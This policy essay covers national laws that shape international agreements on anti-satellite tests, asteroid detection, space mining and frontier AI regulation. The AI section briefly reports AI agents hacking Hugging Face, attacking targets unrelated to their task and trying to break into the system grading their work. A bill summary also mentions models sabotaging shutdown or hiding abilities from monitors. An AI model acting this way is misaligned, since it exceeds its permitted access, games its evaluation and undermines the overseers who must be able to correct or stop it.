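Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, and eight more countries did so by the end of November, including Japan, Germany, Britain and France. On 7 December the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on all states to join them. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. Of the 37, only the United States has destroyed a satellite with a missile.

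The American decision came eight months before the resolution, and American diplomats drafted the resolution using the words of the pledge. The pledge was therefore a template, although the IADC guidelines had included the idea of avoiding long-lived debris for twenty years. The main rival explanation is Russia's test, which alarmed many governments at once when campaigners were already asking for a ban. The test explains the resolution's timing better than its narrow focus on direct-ascent missiles, which matches American policy.

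No treaty has followed. Since 2008, Russia and China have promoted their own treaty, which would ban placing weapons in space but not testing missiles fired from the ground. A UN working group on threats in space ended in 2023 without an agreed report. Hasin (2023) argues in *From "Space Law" to "Space Governance"* that the rival blocs' interests overlap enough for a joint ban on testing. That is plausible because debris also endangers Chinese and Russian satellites, but it already did when both countries voted against the resolution.

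The proposals before the current UN working group on preventing an arms race in space are modest. In July 2026 the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) suggested that states promise not to create large amounts of debris intentionally. This voluntary commitment would be wider than the American pledge in one respect, as it would cover weapons already in orbit as well as missiles launched from the ground.

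### Searching for asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre across could cause harm worldwide, and one 140 metres across could devastate a region. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. In December 2005 Congress extended the search by statute, ordering NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across within fifteen years. The 140-metre threshold came from an estimate in a 2003 NASA study that a search down to that size would remove about 90 percent of the remaining risk from objects smaller than a kilometre.

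NASA missed the 2020 deadline. Astronomers estimate that there are about 25,000 such objects, and by 2025 they had found fewer than half. Congress did not at first fund a dedicated telescope, but NASA now plans to launch one, NEO Surveyor, in 2027 or 2028.

International work on asteroids began separately. COPUOS set up a team on near-Earth objects in 2001, and its technical subcommittee was discussing the team's recommendations in Vienna on 15 February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The General Assembly welcomed the recommendations that December, and two groups began work in 2014:

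- The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and space agencies. It issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth.
- The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together agencies that could deflect an asteroid. It starts planning when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of impact within 50 years.

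Neither group uses the American figures. NASA must search for objects of at least 140 metres, whereas the groups respond to any dangerous object that is found, and the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk was far smaller than 140 metres. The American statute came eight years before the groups, but the UN team that proposed them was older than the statute and had finished its recommendations before the Chelyabinsk explosion. The explosion probably helped to win political support for the groups.

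The United States contributes mainly through money and equipment. NASA coordinates the warning network and pays for most of the telescopes that supply its data. One of them, in Chile, discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent a month later, and on 29 January 2025 the network issued its first impact warning. The planning group met in early February and decided to wait for better data. The estimate peaked at about 3 percent on 18 February, then fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers refined the orbit. YR4 was 40 to 90 metres across, too small to count towards the 2005 target, but it was found by a telescope that NASA funds for that search.

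### The deadlock in COPUOS

COPUOS had fewer than 70 members when it adopted the debris guidelines and has 110 now. *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026) describes how the committee's June 2026 session ended without an agreed report. This left the committee and its subcommittees with no agreed agenda for 2027. Italy, as chair, was to consult members, aiming to settle the agenda at the General Assembly in October.

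One dispute was over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February in favour of "countries in special situations". China and several other delegations refused to give it up. A shortage of money at the UN made agreement harder. It shortened the session by a day, and some documents were ready only on the last afternoon, which left delegations that do not work in English little time to read the draft report.

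The technical work also stalled when an expert group failed to agree on recommendations for sharing satellite operators' contact details and tracking data, though COPUOS had endorsed the underlying guidelines in 2019. Members are considering shorter reports and fewer agenda items, but they want to keep the consensus rule. Martinez points out that the committee's larger membership gives it more legitimacy but forces it to weaken its agreements.

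A five-year limit is therefore unlikely to come from COPUOS soon. The IADC has only 13 member agencies, and regulators can act without any committee, so licences and access to the American market are more likely routes. The General Assembly can vote when COPUOS cannot agree, as it did on anti-satellite missile tests, but its resolution did not change Russian or Chinese policy. COPUOS also hosts talks on space resources, on which several countries have already passed their own laws.

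## Space mining: national ownership laws and the Outer Space Treaty

Space mining is not itself a global catastrophic risk, but it shows that national laws can change how an existing treaty is interpreted. Since 2015, several countries have passed laws that let companies own or trade what they mine in space. The Outer Space Treaty bans national appropriation of the Moon, but its parties disagree about whether the ban covers ice mined there. Governments with mining laws have little hope of amending the treaty, so they have tried to win acceptance for their interpretation.

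### What the treaty leaves open

Governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty in 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to the Moon and neither wanted the other to claim it. The treaty entered into force in October 1967 and now has more than 110 parties. Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space, the Moon and other celestial bodies by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. Article I allows all states to explore and use outer space freely, for the benefit of all countries. Neither article mentions minerals or ice. A state cannot own a lunar crater, but the text does not settle whether a company can own ice it has dug out of one.

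Space agencies want water first. According to *Space Mining*, the American-led Artemis programme plans to use water from the lunar south pole for fuel, radiation shielding and life support, which would avoid the great expense of launching it from Earth. Mining for profit is further off. In *Resource Extraction in Outer Space*, a 2024 panel of lawyers and industry specialists (Reynolds, Verdon and colleagues) heard that it still had no economically viable business case.

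Israel (2019), in *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, sorted the legal opinions into three positions:

- The preclusive position is that nobody may use space resources until states agree on rules that expressly allow it, perhaps with a scheme for sharing the benefits.
- The constrained position is that nobody can own resources in place, but the treaty does not categorically forbid using them once someone has removed them.
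- The maximalist position is that states may recognise property rights in celestial bodies themselves.

Israel had been a State Department lawyer and then general counsel of Planetary Resources, an American company that hoped to mine asteroids. He defends the constrained position, which both employers favoured. He knew of no state that considered the maximalist position compatible with the treaty.

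Supporters of the constrained position argue mainly that the treaty does not mention resources and that Article I grants freedom of use. The Space Review calls it the "consensus position" that Article II does not cover natural resources, because it does not expressly mention them. They also compare space to the high seas, which no state may claim but where anyone may catch fish and sell them.

Opponents answer that Article II bars appropriation by "use", and that mining uses up part of the celestial body. They can also cite the 1966 negotiations, in which the Belgian delegate remarked that several delegations had understood non-appropriation to cover private property titles as well as sovereignty. Apparently no one contradicted this. The remark is fair evidence against private ownership of land on the Moon, but the delegate did not discuss material already extracted.

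Governments tried to fill the gap with the Moon Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1979. It declares the Moon and its natural resources to be the "common heritage of mankind". Its parties must set up an international regime for mining once mining is about to become feasible, partly to share the benefits equitably. The United States, the Soviet Union and China did not join. Eighteen states had joined by 2019, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 reduced the number to 17.

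In Antena 3's *Cine deține Luna*, a Romanian summary of a *New York Times* article, Durham University professor Bleddyn Bowen says earlier attempts to settle the question failed because the stakes were too low to force a solution. Nobody knew how many resources the Moon contained or had an affordable way to extract them. Bowen thinks everyone is content with the legal grey area for now.

The American government took the constrained position during the debate over the Moon Agreement. Israel traces this position to statements by Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the State Department's legal adviser in 1979 and 1980. The agreement bars ownership of natural resources "in place", and American officials read that phrase as allowing ownership of resources after extraction. Congress therefore based the law of 2015 on an existing interpretation.

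### The four national laws

By 2015 Planetary Resources and a few other companies were raising money to mine asteroids, and their investors wanted to know whether the companies would own what they mined. *Space Mining in Practice*, from the European Society of International Law, cites this demand for certainty as part of the reason countries began to legislate.

President Barack Obama signed the Space Resource Exploration and Utilization Act on 25 November 2015. It gives American citizens and companies the right "to possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any space resource they obtain "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States". Congress added that the United States was not asserting sovereignty over or ownership of any celestial body.

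The Act's reference to international obligations means that it gives companies no rights if the Outer Space Treaty forbids all mining. Congress evidently assumed that some mining was lawful, but left officials to decide which missions complied with those obligations. Durrani, in *Interpreting "Space Resources Obtained"*, argues for an even narrower reading, in which the Act protects resources that a company already has but doesn't authorise anyone to extract them. That reading is possible, though such a law would have been of little use to investors.

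Luxembourg followed in July 2017 with a shorter rule. Article 1 of its law states that space resources can be owned, without the American qualification about international obligations, though a later article requires operators to respect those obligations. In its explanation of the bill, the government had compared space resources to fish. Luxembourg, a small state with a large finance industry, was competing for the same companies that had wanted the American law. It had invested in Planetary Resources in 2016, and its law was open to any company with its registered office in the country, regardless of who owned the shares.

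The United Arab Emirates covered space mining in a general space law of December 2019. The law left the cabinet to set conditions for permits to explore, exploit and use space resources, including buying, selling and transporting them. It did not declare that anyone owns these resources, but permits to buy and sell them make sense only if somebody can own them.

Japan's parliament passed the most detailed of the four laws in June 2021. A company that mines under a government-approved plan owns any resource it takes possession of with the intention of owning it. The government normally publishes the plan so that other operators know where and when the company will work. The law also commits the government to working towards internationally consistent rules.

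| | United States, 2015 | Luxembourg, 2017 | United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Japan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Citizens own what they lawfully obtain | Space resources can be owned | Implied by permits for purchase and sale | The operator owns what it takes under an approved plan |
| Who benefits | American citizens and companies | Companies with their registered office in Luxembourg | Permit holders | Licensed operators |
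| Advance approval | Through existing launch and payload reviews | Written authorisation for each mission | Permit on terms set by the cabinet | Licence and approved plan |

All four governments let companies own and sell the material they extract, and none claims territory. But the laws differ too much in structure for the American Act to have been their template. It set a precedent by showing the other three governments that a major space power would openly defend this interpretation. More countries are legislating, and Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws* cites a comprehensive space law that Italy enacted in June 2025.

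### From American policy to the Artemis Accords

The first Trump administration tried to get other governments to endorse the American interpretation. In an executive order of 6 April 2020, President Trump told the State Department to encourage international support for the recovery and use of space resources, and to seek joint statements and arrangements with other countries. He also told it to object if anyone treated the Moon Agreement as customary international law. The order cited the 2015 Act and required a report on progress within 180 days.

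Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and the United States signed the Artemis Accords on 13 October 2020. The Accords set out non-binding principles for civil space exploration, such as releasing scientific data and helping astronauts in distress. Signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, and that contracts for these resources should be consistent with the treaty. The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around operations on the Moon, so that one mission does not damage another.

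In late October 2026, Vietnam became the 78th country to sign the Artemis Accords, according to NASA. A month earlier, when 76 countries had signed, NASA (2026) calculated that they included nearly two-thirds of the Outer Space Treaty's signatories. Russia and China have not signed the Accords. Several parties to the Moon Agreement have, including Australia and Mexico. Saudi Arabia signed in 2022 and then gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement.

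The number of signatures overstates agreement on mining. Governments sign the Accords as a whole, partly to cooperate with NASA or to gain standing as spacefaring nations, and many have no plans to mine. SpacePolicyOnline's *Latvia and Jordan Join Artemis Accords* (2026) notes that the principles apply only to governments' civil activities, so they do not directly govern the companies the national laws were written to help. Still, each signatory has formally accepted that extraction can be lawful and would find it awkward to argue the opposite later.

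In September 2020 NASA tried to support these statements with a purchase, offering to buy samples of 50 to 500 grams of lunar soil from any company that could collect them. Jim Bridenstine, the NASA administrator, said the aim was to establish a norm that companies could extract and sell resources in compliance with the treaty. NASA had no pressing scientific need for the soil. Companies only had to collect it, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon, without bringing it back to Earth.

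In December 2020 NASA awarded three companies four contracts, worth $25,001 in total, to buy material they would mine on the Moon. It hoped to set a precedent for a government buying mined material from a private owner, but by the middle of 2025 none of the purchases had been completed. The Japanese company ispace won two of the contracts through its Japanese and European branches, and in 2022 it received the first licence under Japan's law, but its landers crashed in 2023 and 2025. Lunar Outpost, an American company, had bid one dollar. Its rover reached the Moon in March 2025 but never left its lander, which fell over on arrival. Masten Space Systems went bankrupt.

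### Whether national laws can settle what the treaty means

In space law, legislatures used to act after diplomats. Israel's example is satellite photography of the Earth, which many developing countries feared would expose their resources to richer states. COPUOS negotiated for a decade before the General Assembly unanimously adopted principles in 1986, and Congress applied them to private American operators in 1992. With mining, legislatures chose an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty before states had agreed on one. Israel warns that a treaty may get less respect in a legislature than in a negotiation, because the foreign ministry's lawyers are only one of many interest groups there.

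The case for the new laws rests on the rule that later practice can show how the parties to a treaty interpret it. Supporters can cite practice from long before 2015. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, and Soviet probes about 300 grams. Both governments treated the material as theirs, giving some away and exchanging some with each other. In 1993 Sotheby's sold a few specks of Soviet lunar soil to a private buyer, apparently without protest from any government. The national laws and the Accords extended the same treatment to commercial mining.

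Philip De Man examined this argument in a 2017 article on domestic legislation and the basic principles of space law. He also wrote a paper on Luxembourg's law, describing its relationship with the international framework as "contentious" in the title. A few statutes cannot show what more than a hundred parties to the treaty have agreed. The samples are also weak support, because Article I expressly protects scientific investigation. A government that tolerates collecting rocks for research has not necessarily accepted extracting them for sale.

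Russia has opposed the unilateral approach since the American Act, arguing in COPUOS that states should settle the matter together. After Trump's order of April 2020, a deputy head of its space agency compared the American policy to past attempts to seize territory. Iran (2026) told the COPUOS legal subcommittee in April that Articles I and II rule out appropriation by states, private entities or individuals. A year earlier, Mexico, a signatory of the Accords, took a milder line, insisting that any legislation on space resources be fully compatible with existing treaties (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*).

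In *Science* in October 2020, Aaron Boley and Michael Byers of the University of British Columbia argued that the United States was using the Artemis Accords and NASA's purchases of lunar material to get its preferred interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty accepted without multilateral negotiation. They urged other states to object, since silence can legally count as acceptance of an interpretation.

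Supporters have replied that the treaty prohibits less than the critics claim. In December 2015 the International Institute of Space Law, an association of space lawyers, called the American Act one possible interpretation of the treaty and said it remained to be seen whether other states shared it. Between 2016 and 2019 the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, made up of officials, companies and academics, drafted "building blocks" for an international framework. IISL's *Space Resources* explains that the Hague group assumed extraction was lawful if operators respected the ban on national appropriation, and adds that a permanent human presence in space would be unaffordable without local water, oxygen and fuel. That is a good reason for states to permit mining, but it does not show that they have already permitted it.

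National laws and the Artemis Accords do not yet settle the treaty's meaning. The Accords could count even though they are not binding, because an agreement on interpretation need not be a legal instrument. But all the treaty's parties must accept such an agreement, at least by silence, and Russia has objected. Until Russia and the other opposing states drop their objections, a court could use the laws and the Accords only as a supplementary aid to interpretation. The laws and the Accords have nevertheless made it harder to argue that the treaty prohibits ownership of mined resources, because nearly two-thirds of the treaty's signatories have now endorsed a statement that contradicts that view.

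Even if the American interpretation prevailed, companies would find their rights to space resources hard to enforce in practice. Aganaba's *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation* considers whether anyone could enforce such rights. A company could enforce a title under American law against another American company in an American court, but it would have much more difficulty against a Chinese operator on the Moon unless China recognised the title. Only an agreement between states can make ownership under national law secure against everyone.

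### The draft principles in COPUOS

The national laws also led the UN to take up the question. In April 2016, five months after the American Act, the legal subcommittee of COPUOS agreed to begin a general exchange of views on space resources. Belgium and Greece proposed in 2019 that a working group develop an international regime. The United States told the subcommittee in 2021 that it saw "neither a need nor a practical basis" for such a regime, according to Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee* (2021), but it accepted a working group with a pragmatic plan of work. Belgium and Greece both signed the Artemis Accords in early 2024 but remained interested in common rules.

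The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* sets out the group's mandate to study existing law, assess whether a further framework would help and draft initial recommended principles. The group is due to finish the principles in 2027. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space would then have to approve them by consensus, and the General Assembly could adopt them in a resolution, but they would not be a treaty.

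The group's leaders circulated the first draft in March 2025. The revised version of July 2025, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), shows most clearly where governments differed. It marks disputed words with square brackets and separates principles on which there seemed to be a general common understanding (Part 1) from proposals on which there was none (Part 2).

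| Passage in the July 2025 draft | Closest earlier text | Place in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Space resources are "abiotic" resources that operators can extract or recover | American Act of 2015, by way of the Hague building blocks | Part 1, with some words in brackets |
| States must authorise and supervise private mining | Outer Space Treaty, Article VI; Luxembourg's and Japan's laws apply the same duty | Part 1 |
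| Extraction is not inherently national appropriation | Artemis Accords | Part 2 |
| States may declare temporary safety zones | Artemis Accords | Part 2 |
| Later rules may cover the sharing of benefits and the protection of special areas | Moon Agreement | Part 2 |

The clause on extraction matches the Accords almost word for word, including the unusual phrase "does not inherently constitute". Some delegations wanted to make it subject to the draft's ban on appropriation, and others wanted it to cover the use of resources as well as their extraction. Delegations still had no common understanding of the clause in the October 2025 draft, according to *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) by Space Renaissance International, a campaign group with observer status in COPUOS.

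The definition of a space resource is a better sign of a national statute's influence. In 2015 Congress defined it as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space". The Hague group kept those words and added that the resource must be extractable or recoverable. The COPUOS draft uses the Hague version, with "in situ" in brackets. "Abiotic" is a biologist's word for non-living that diplomats would be unlikely to choose on their own. One delegation's alternative preamble mentions both the building blocks and the Accords by name. Part 1 does not include the main rule of the national laws, that a company owns what it extracts. A bracketed phrase in Part 2 would leave ownership and its transfer to later work.

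Other passages come from the Moon Agreement. The suggestion that states consider "international preserves" on the Moon repeats much of one of its articles, and the phrase "rational management" of resources is also taken from it. The Orange County Bar Association's *Lunar Space Resource Utilization* (2025) doubts that the big space powers will accept a text so close to an agreement that none of them joined. It singles out the reference to "equitable access", which resembles the benefit sharing that kept the United States out in 1979.

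Safety zones are controversial because the best sites for ice are few and small. A zone that keeps other landers at a safe distance could keep them away from the ice, and Article I guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. In a paper in *Global Environmental Politics*, Rabitz and Yap argue that the first countries to build large installations could hold territory in practice without claiming it. They propose a moratorium on industrial activity on the Moon until governments agree on rules. Nobody is mining yet, so a halt would disrupt little now, but the countries closest to mining would have to accept it.

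The working group held four formal and four informal meetings during the subcommittee's session in April 2026, and two before it. Its chair, the Australian law professor Steven Freeland, reported that delegates were going through the preamble, definitions and principles in order. They planned up to six more meetings before the next session and hoped to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The subcommittee endorsed his report without objection.

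Freeland produced a consolidated draft in time for the first of these meetings, on 24 September. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) writes that the draft selects, combines or removes alternatives from earlier drafts, and sees agreement emerging on some of its wording. Ünüvar advises the Moon Village Association, a group that promotes lunar settlement and has observer status in COPUOS, so may be inclined to optimism. Member states can still reopen any part of the draft before the April 2027 session, and the deadlock at the June 2026 COPUOS session also puts the timetable at risk.

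China and Russia have reasons to want an international agreement on space mining. In a position paper on space governance published in October 2026, China called for the UN to be the main channel for making rules and for commercial operators to obey national and international law. Russia's space agency has proposed making the development of lunar and asteroid resources a state priority after 2036, according to TASS's *Russia may begin exploration and development of Moon resources after 2036*. A government that plans to extract resources itself will find it hard to argue that the Outer Space Treaty forbids extraction, and is more likely to object to rules that favour whoever arrives first.

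### How much the national laws contributed

The American Act came five years before the Artemis Accords and six before the working group, but the American interpretation was 36 years older than the Act. Trump's 2020 order is the best evidence that the Act influenced the Accords, because it cites the Act and directs diplomats to seek support abroad. There is no comparable record of COPUOS delegates borrowing from a national statute, and they could have taken the definition's wording entirely from the Hague group.

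NASA's plans are the main alternative explanation for the Accords. NASA intended to use lunar ice and needed partners who would not call this unlawful, so it would probably have sought a clause on resources even without the 2015 Act. The Act did more to start the debate in COPUOS. The Legal Subcommittee had not made space resources a separate agenda item while the American position existed only in diplomatic statements, but it did so within months of Congress giving companies a legal right to them.

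Seabed mining is the nearest precedent, and it suggests that national laws can influence a negotiation without determining its outcome. In 1980, while governments were negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the US Congress passed a law that let American companies mine the deep seabed under licence and disclaimed sovereignty over it. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union passed similar laws in the next two years. The 1982 convention nevertheless put seabed mining under an international authority, and most industrial countries refused to join on those terms. An agreement in 1994 removed production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and most of those countries then joined. By then the Cold War had ended and low metal prices had made seabed mining unattractive, so the national laws were not the only reason for the change. The United States got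 most of what it had asked for but has still not ratified the convention.

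## Artificial intelligence: national laws as candidates for an international agreement

Countries with space mining laws are arguing over an existing treaty. No treaty yet limits the most capable AI systems, so national AI laws could only influence a future one. These systems, often called frontier models, are general-purpose models that a few companies train with the most computing power. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or that it could escape its developer's control.

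In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. That September, Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was small, and Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. Members of Congress cited the attack when they proposed new laws that autumn.

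### What the existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. As an EU regulation, it works like a national law. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models to this category. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

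The Commission has begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which of them had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reported in November (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. It also summarised an open letter in which researchers and members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check for itself how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

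California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require the state to approve models or set a limit on acceptable risk, so each company in effect writes its own standard.

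New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, after the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Developers do not have to comply until 1 January 2027.

China has no single AI statute. Under interim measures from August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, it cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. The company must also keep out content the state forbids and, since September 2025, label AI-generated material. China's rules are stricter than the EU's or California's in requiring official review before launch. But the review focuses on political content, and the measures do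 not cover models a company develops without offering them to the public. An official safety framework, revised in 2025, discusses the loss of human control over AI but is not binding.

### The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the first binding treaty on AI. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval four days later. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, argues that the treaty mirrors the Act's risk-based approach and that this shows the EU's influence over the treaty.

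The record only partly supports the idea that the EU's AI Act set a precedent for the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The Council began studying a possible treaty in 2019, before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but negotiators did not start drafting until 2022. That November, EU governments authorised the Commission to negotiate on the Union's behalf. The Commission therefore had good reason to resist any treaty text that conflicted with its own draft law.

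The two texts differ considerably. The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for those it classes as high-risk. The convention has no such categories. It asks governments to adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm, and to consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. Both texts define an AI system in nearly the same words because both took the definition from one that the OECD revised in November 2023. The convention and the Act were parallel projects, so although the draft Act was a precedent for the convention, the convention was not modelled on it.

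American influence is easier to identify. The convention lets each government choose whether to apply its terms directly to private companies or take other measures. Javadi reports that the United States and its non-European allies wanted this option, and that the EU accepted it because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. He traces the American position to President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which he says covered only federal agencies, but the order also required private developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A simpler explanation is that Congress had passed no general law regulating private AI developers, and American negotiators did not want to promise one.

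The EU also intends to use the AI Act to implement the convention. The convention does little about catastrophic risk because it has no rules specific to frontier models and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

### The American bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years would also have to publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit.

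The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would have to hire an outside assessor licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. The assessor would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's precautions were adequate. Precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about that. The company would choose and pay its assessor, as companies do with financial auditors, but an assessor that lost its independence from the industry could lose its licence.

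An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewal possible if the danger persisted. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

| Law or bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Outside check |
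|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Test, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| China's interim measures, 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Security assessment, content controls | The regulator reviews services before launch |
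| California's SB 53, 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a risk framework, report incidents within 15 days | The state attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, bill of 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Framework, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Licensed assessors; the commerce secretary can suspend a model |

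The FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from state laws. Its definition of a catastrophic risk follows California's almost word for word, covering an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is also California's, and matches the one in Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 72-hour deadline is New York's. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets of this ban.

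The bill does not tell the government to negotiate with other countries. The closest it comes is requiring companies to draw on widely accepted "national, international, and industry approaches" in their frameworks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists a title on research, development and international cooperation in an earlier, broader version, the 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. One backer of that draft told reporters that it would position the United States "to set the global standard on AI", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The July bill left out the title on cooperation and turned only one part of the draft into legislation, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

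One clause of the bill could hinder an international agreement. It would make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If a president agreed with another government to halt a dangerous kind of training, officials would have to justify an order for each model or ask Congress for a new law.

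The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. If the secretary of homeland security found that a serious incident had occurred, the secretary could order them to take these steps, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Incidents would include a model sabotaging an attempt to shut it down or hiding its abilities from a monitor, so the government could act before anyone died. The bill lets officials investigate outside the United States where the law allows it, but it does not call for talks with other countries.

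A bill from California Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley would direct the government to negotiate AI safeguards with China. Of the bills introduced this year, it most closely resembles the 1992 nuclear testing law, which required the president to plan for a multilateral ban. The 1992 law also halted American tests, whereas a bill that only orders negotiations would give US diplomats no domestic restraint to offer.

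None of these bills had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter bill that would permanently ban the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Like the bills on DNA screening, the AI bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first.

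### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that the steps did not have to happen strictly in that order. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require other companies to do the same.

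The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and was mainly about American legislation. It set out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Amodei repeated the third step, asking the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. The essay therefore treats a domestic law and talks with China as parallel tasks, and does not offer the law as a text for other countries to adopt.

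The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes more of Amodei's argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wants federal law, unlike the FRONTIER Act, to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. He also supports three bills to tighten controls on chip exports to China. Mowshowitz agrees with most of this but doubts that the rules would effectively constrain companies. Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its own use.

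### Which should come first

Supporters of legislating at home first say that Congress can act without waiting for China, and that a law would create the means of checking compliance. Amodei calls evaluators inside companies the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI have so far let evaluators in without giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies would surely be more guarded with inspectors from a rival power. That is a reason to work out inspection at home before putting it into a treaty, but it also suggests that the national stage could last for years.

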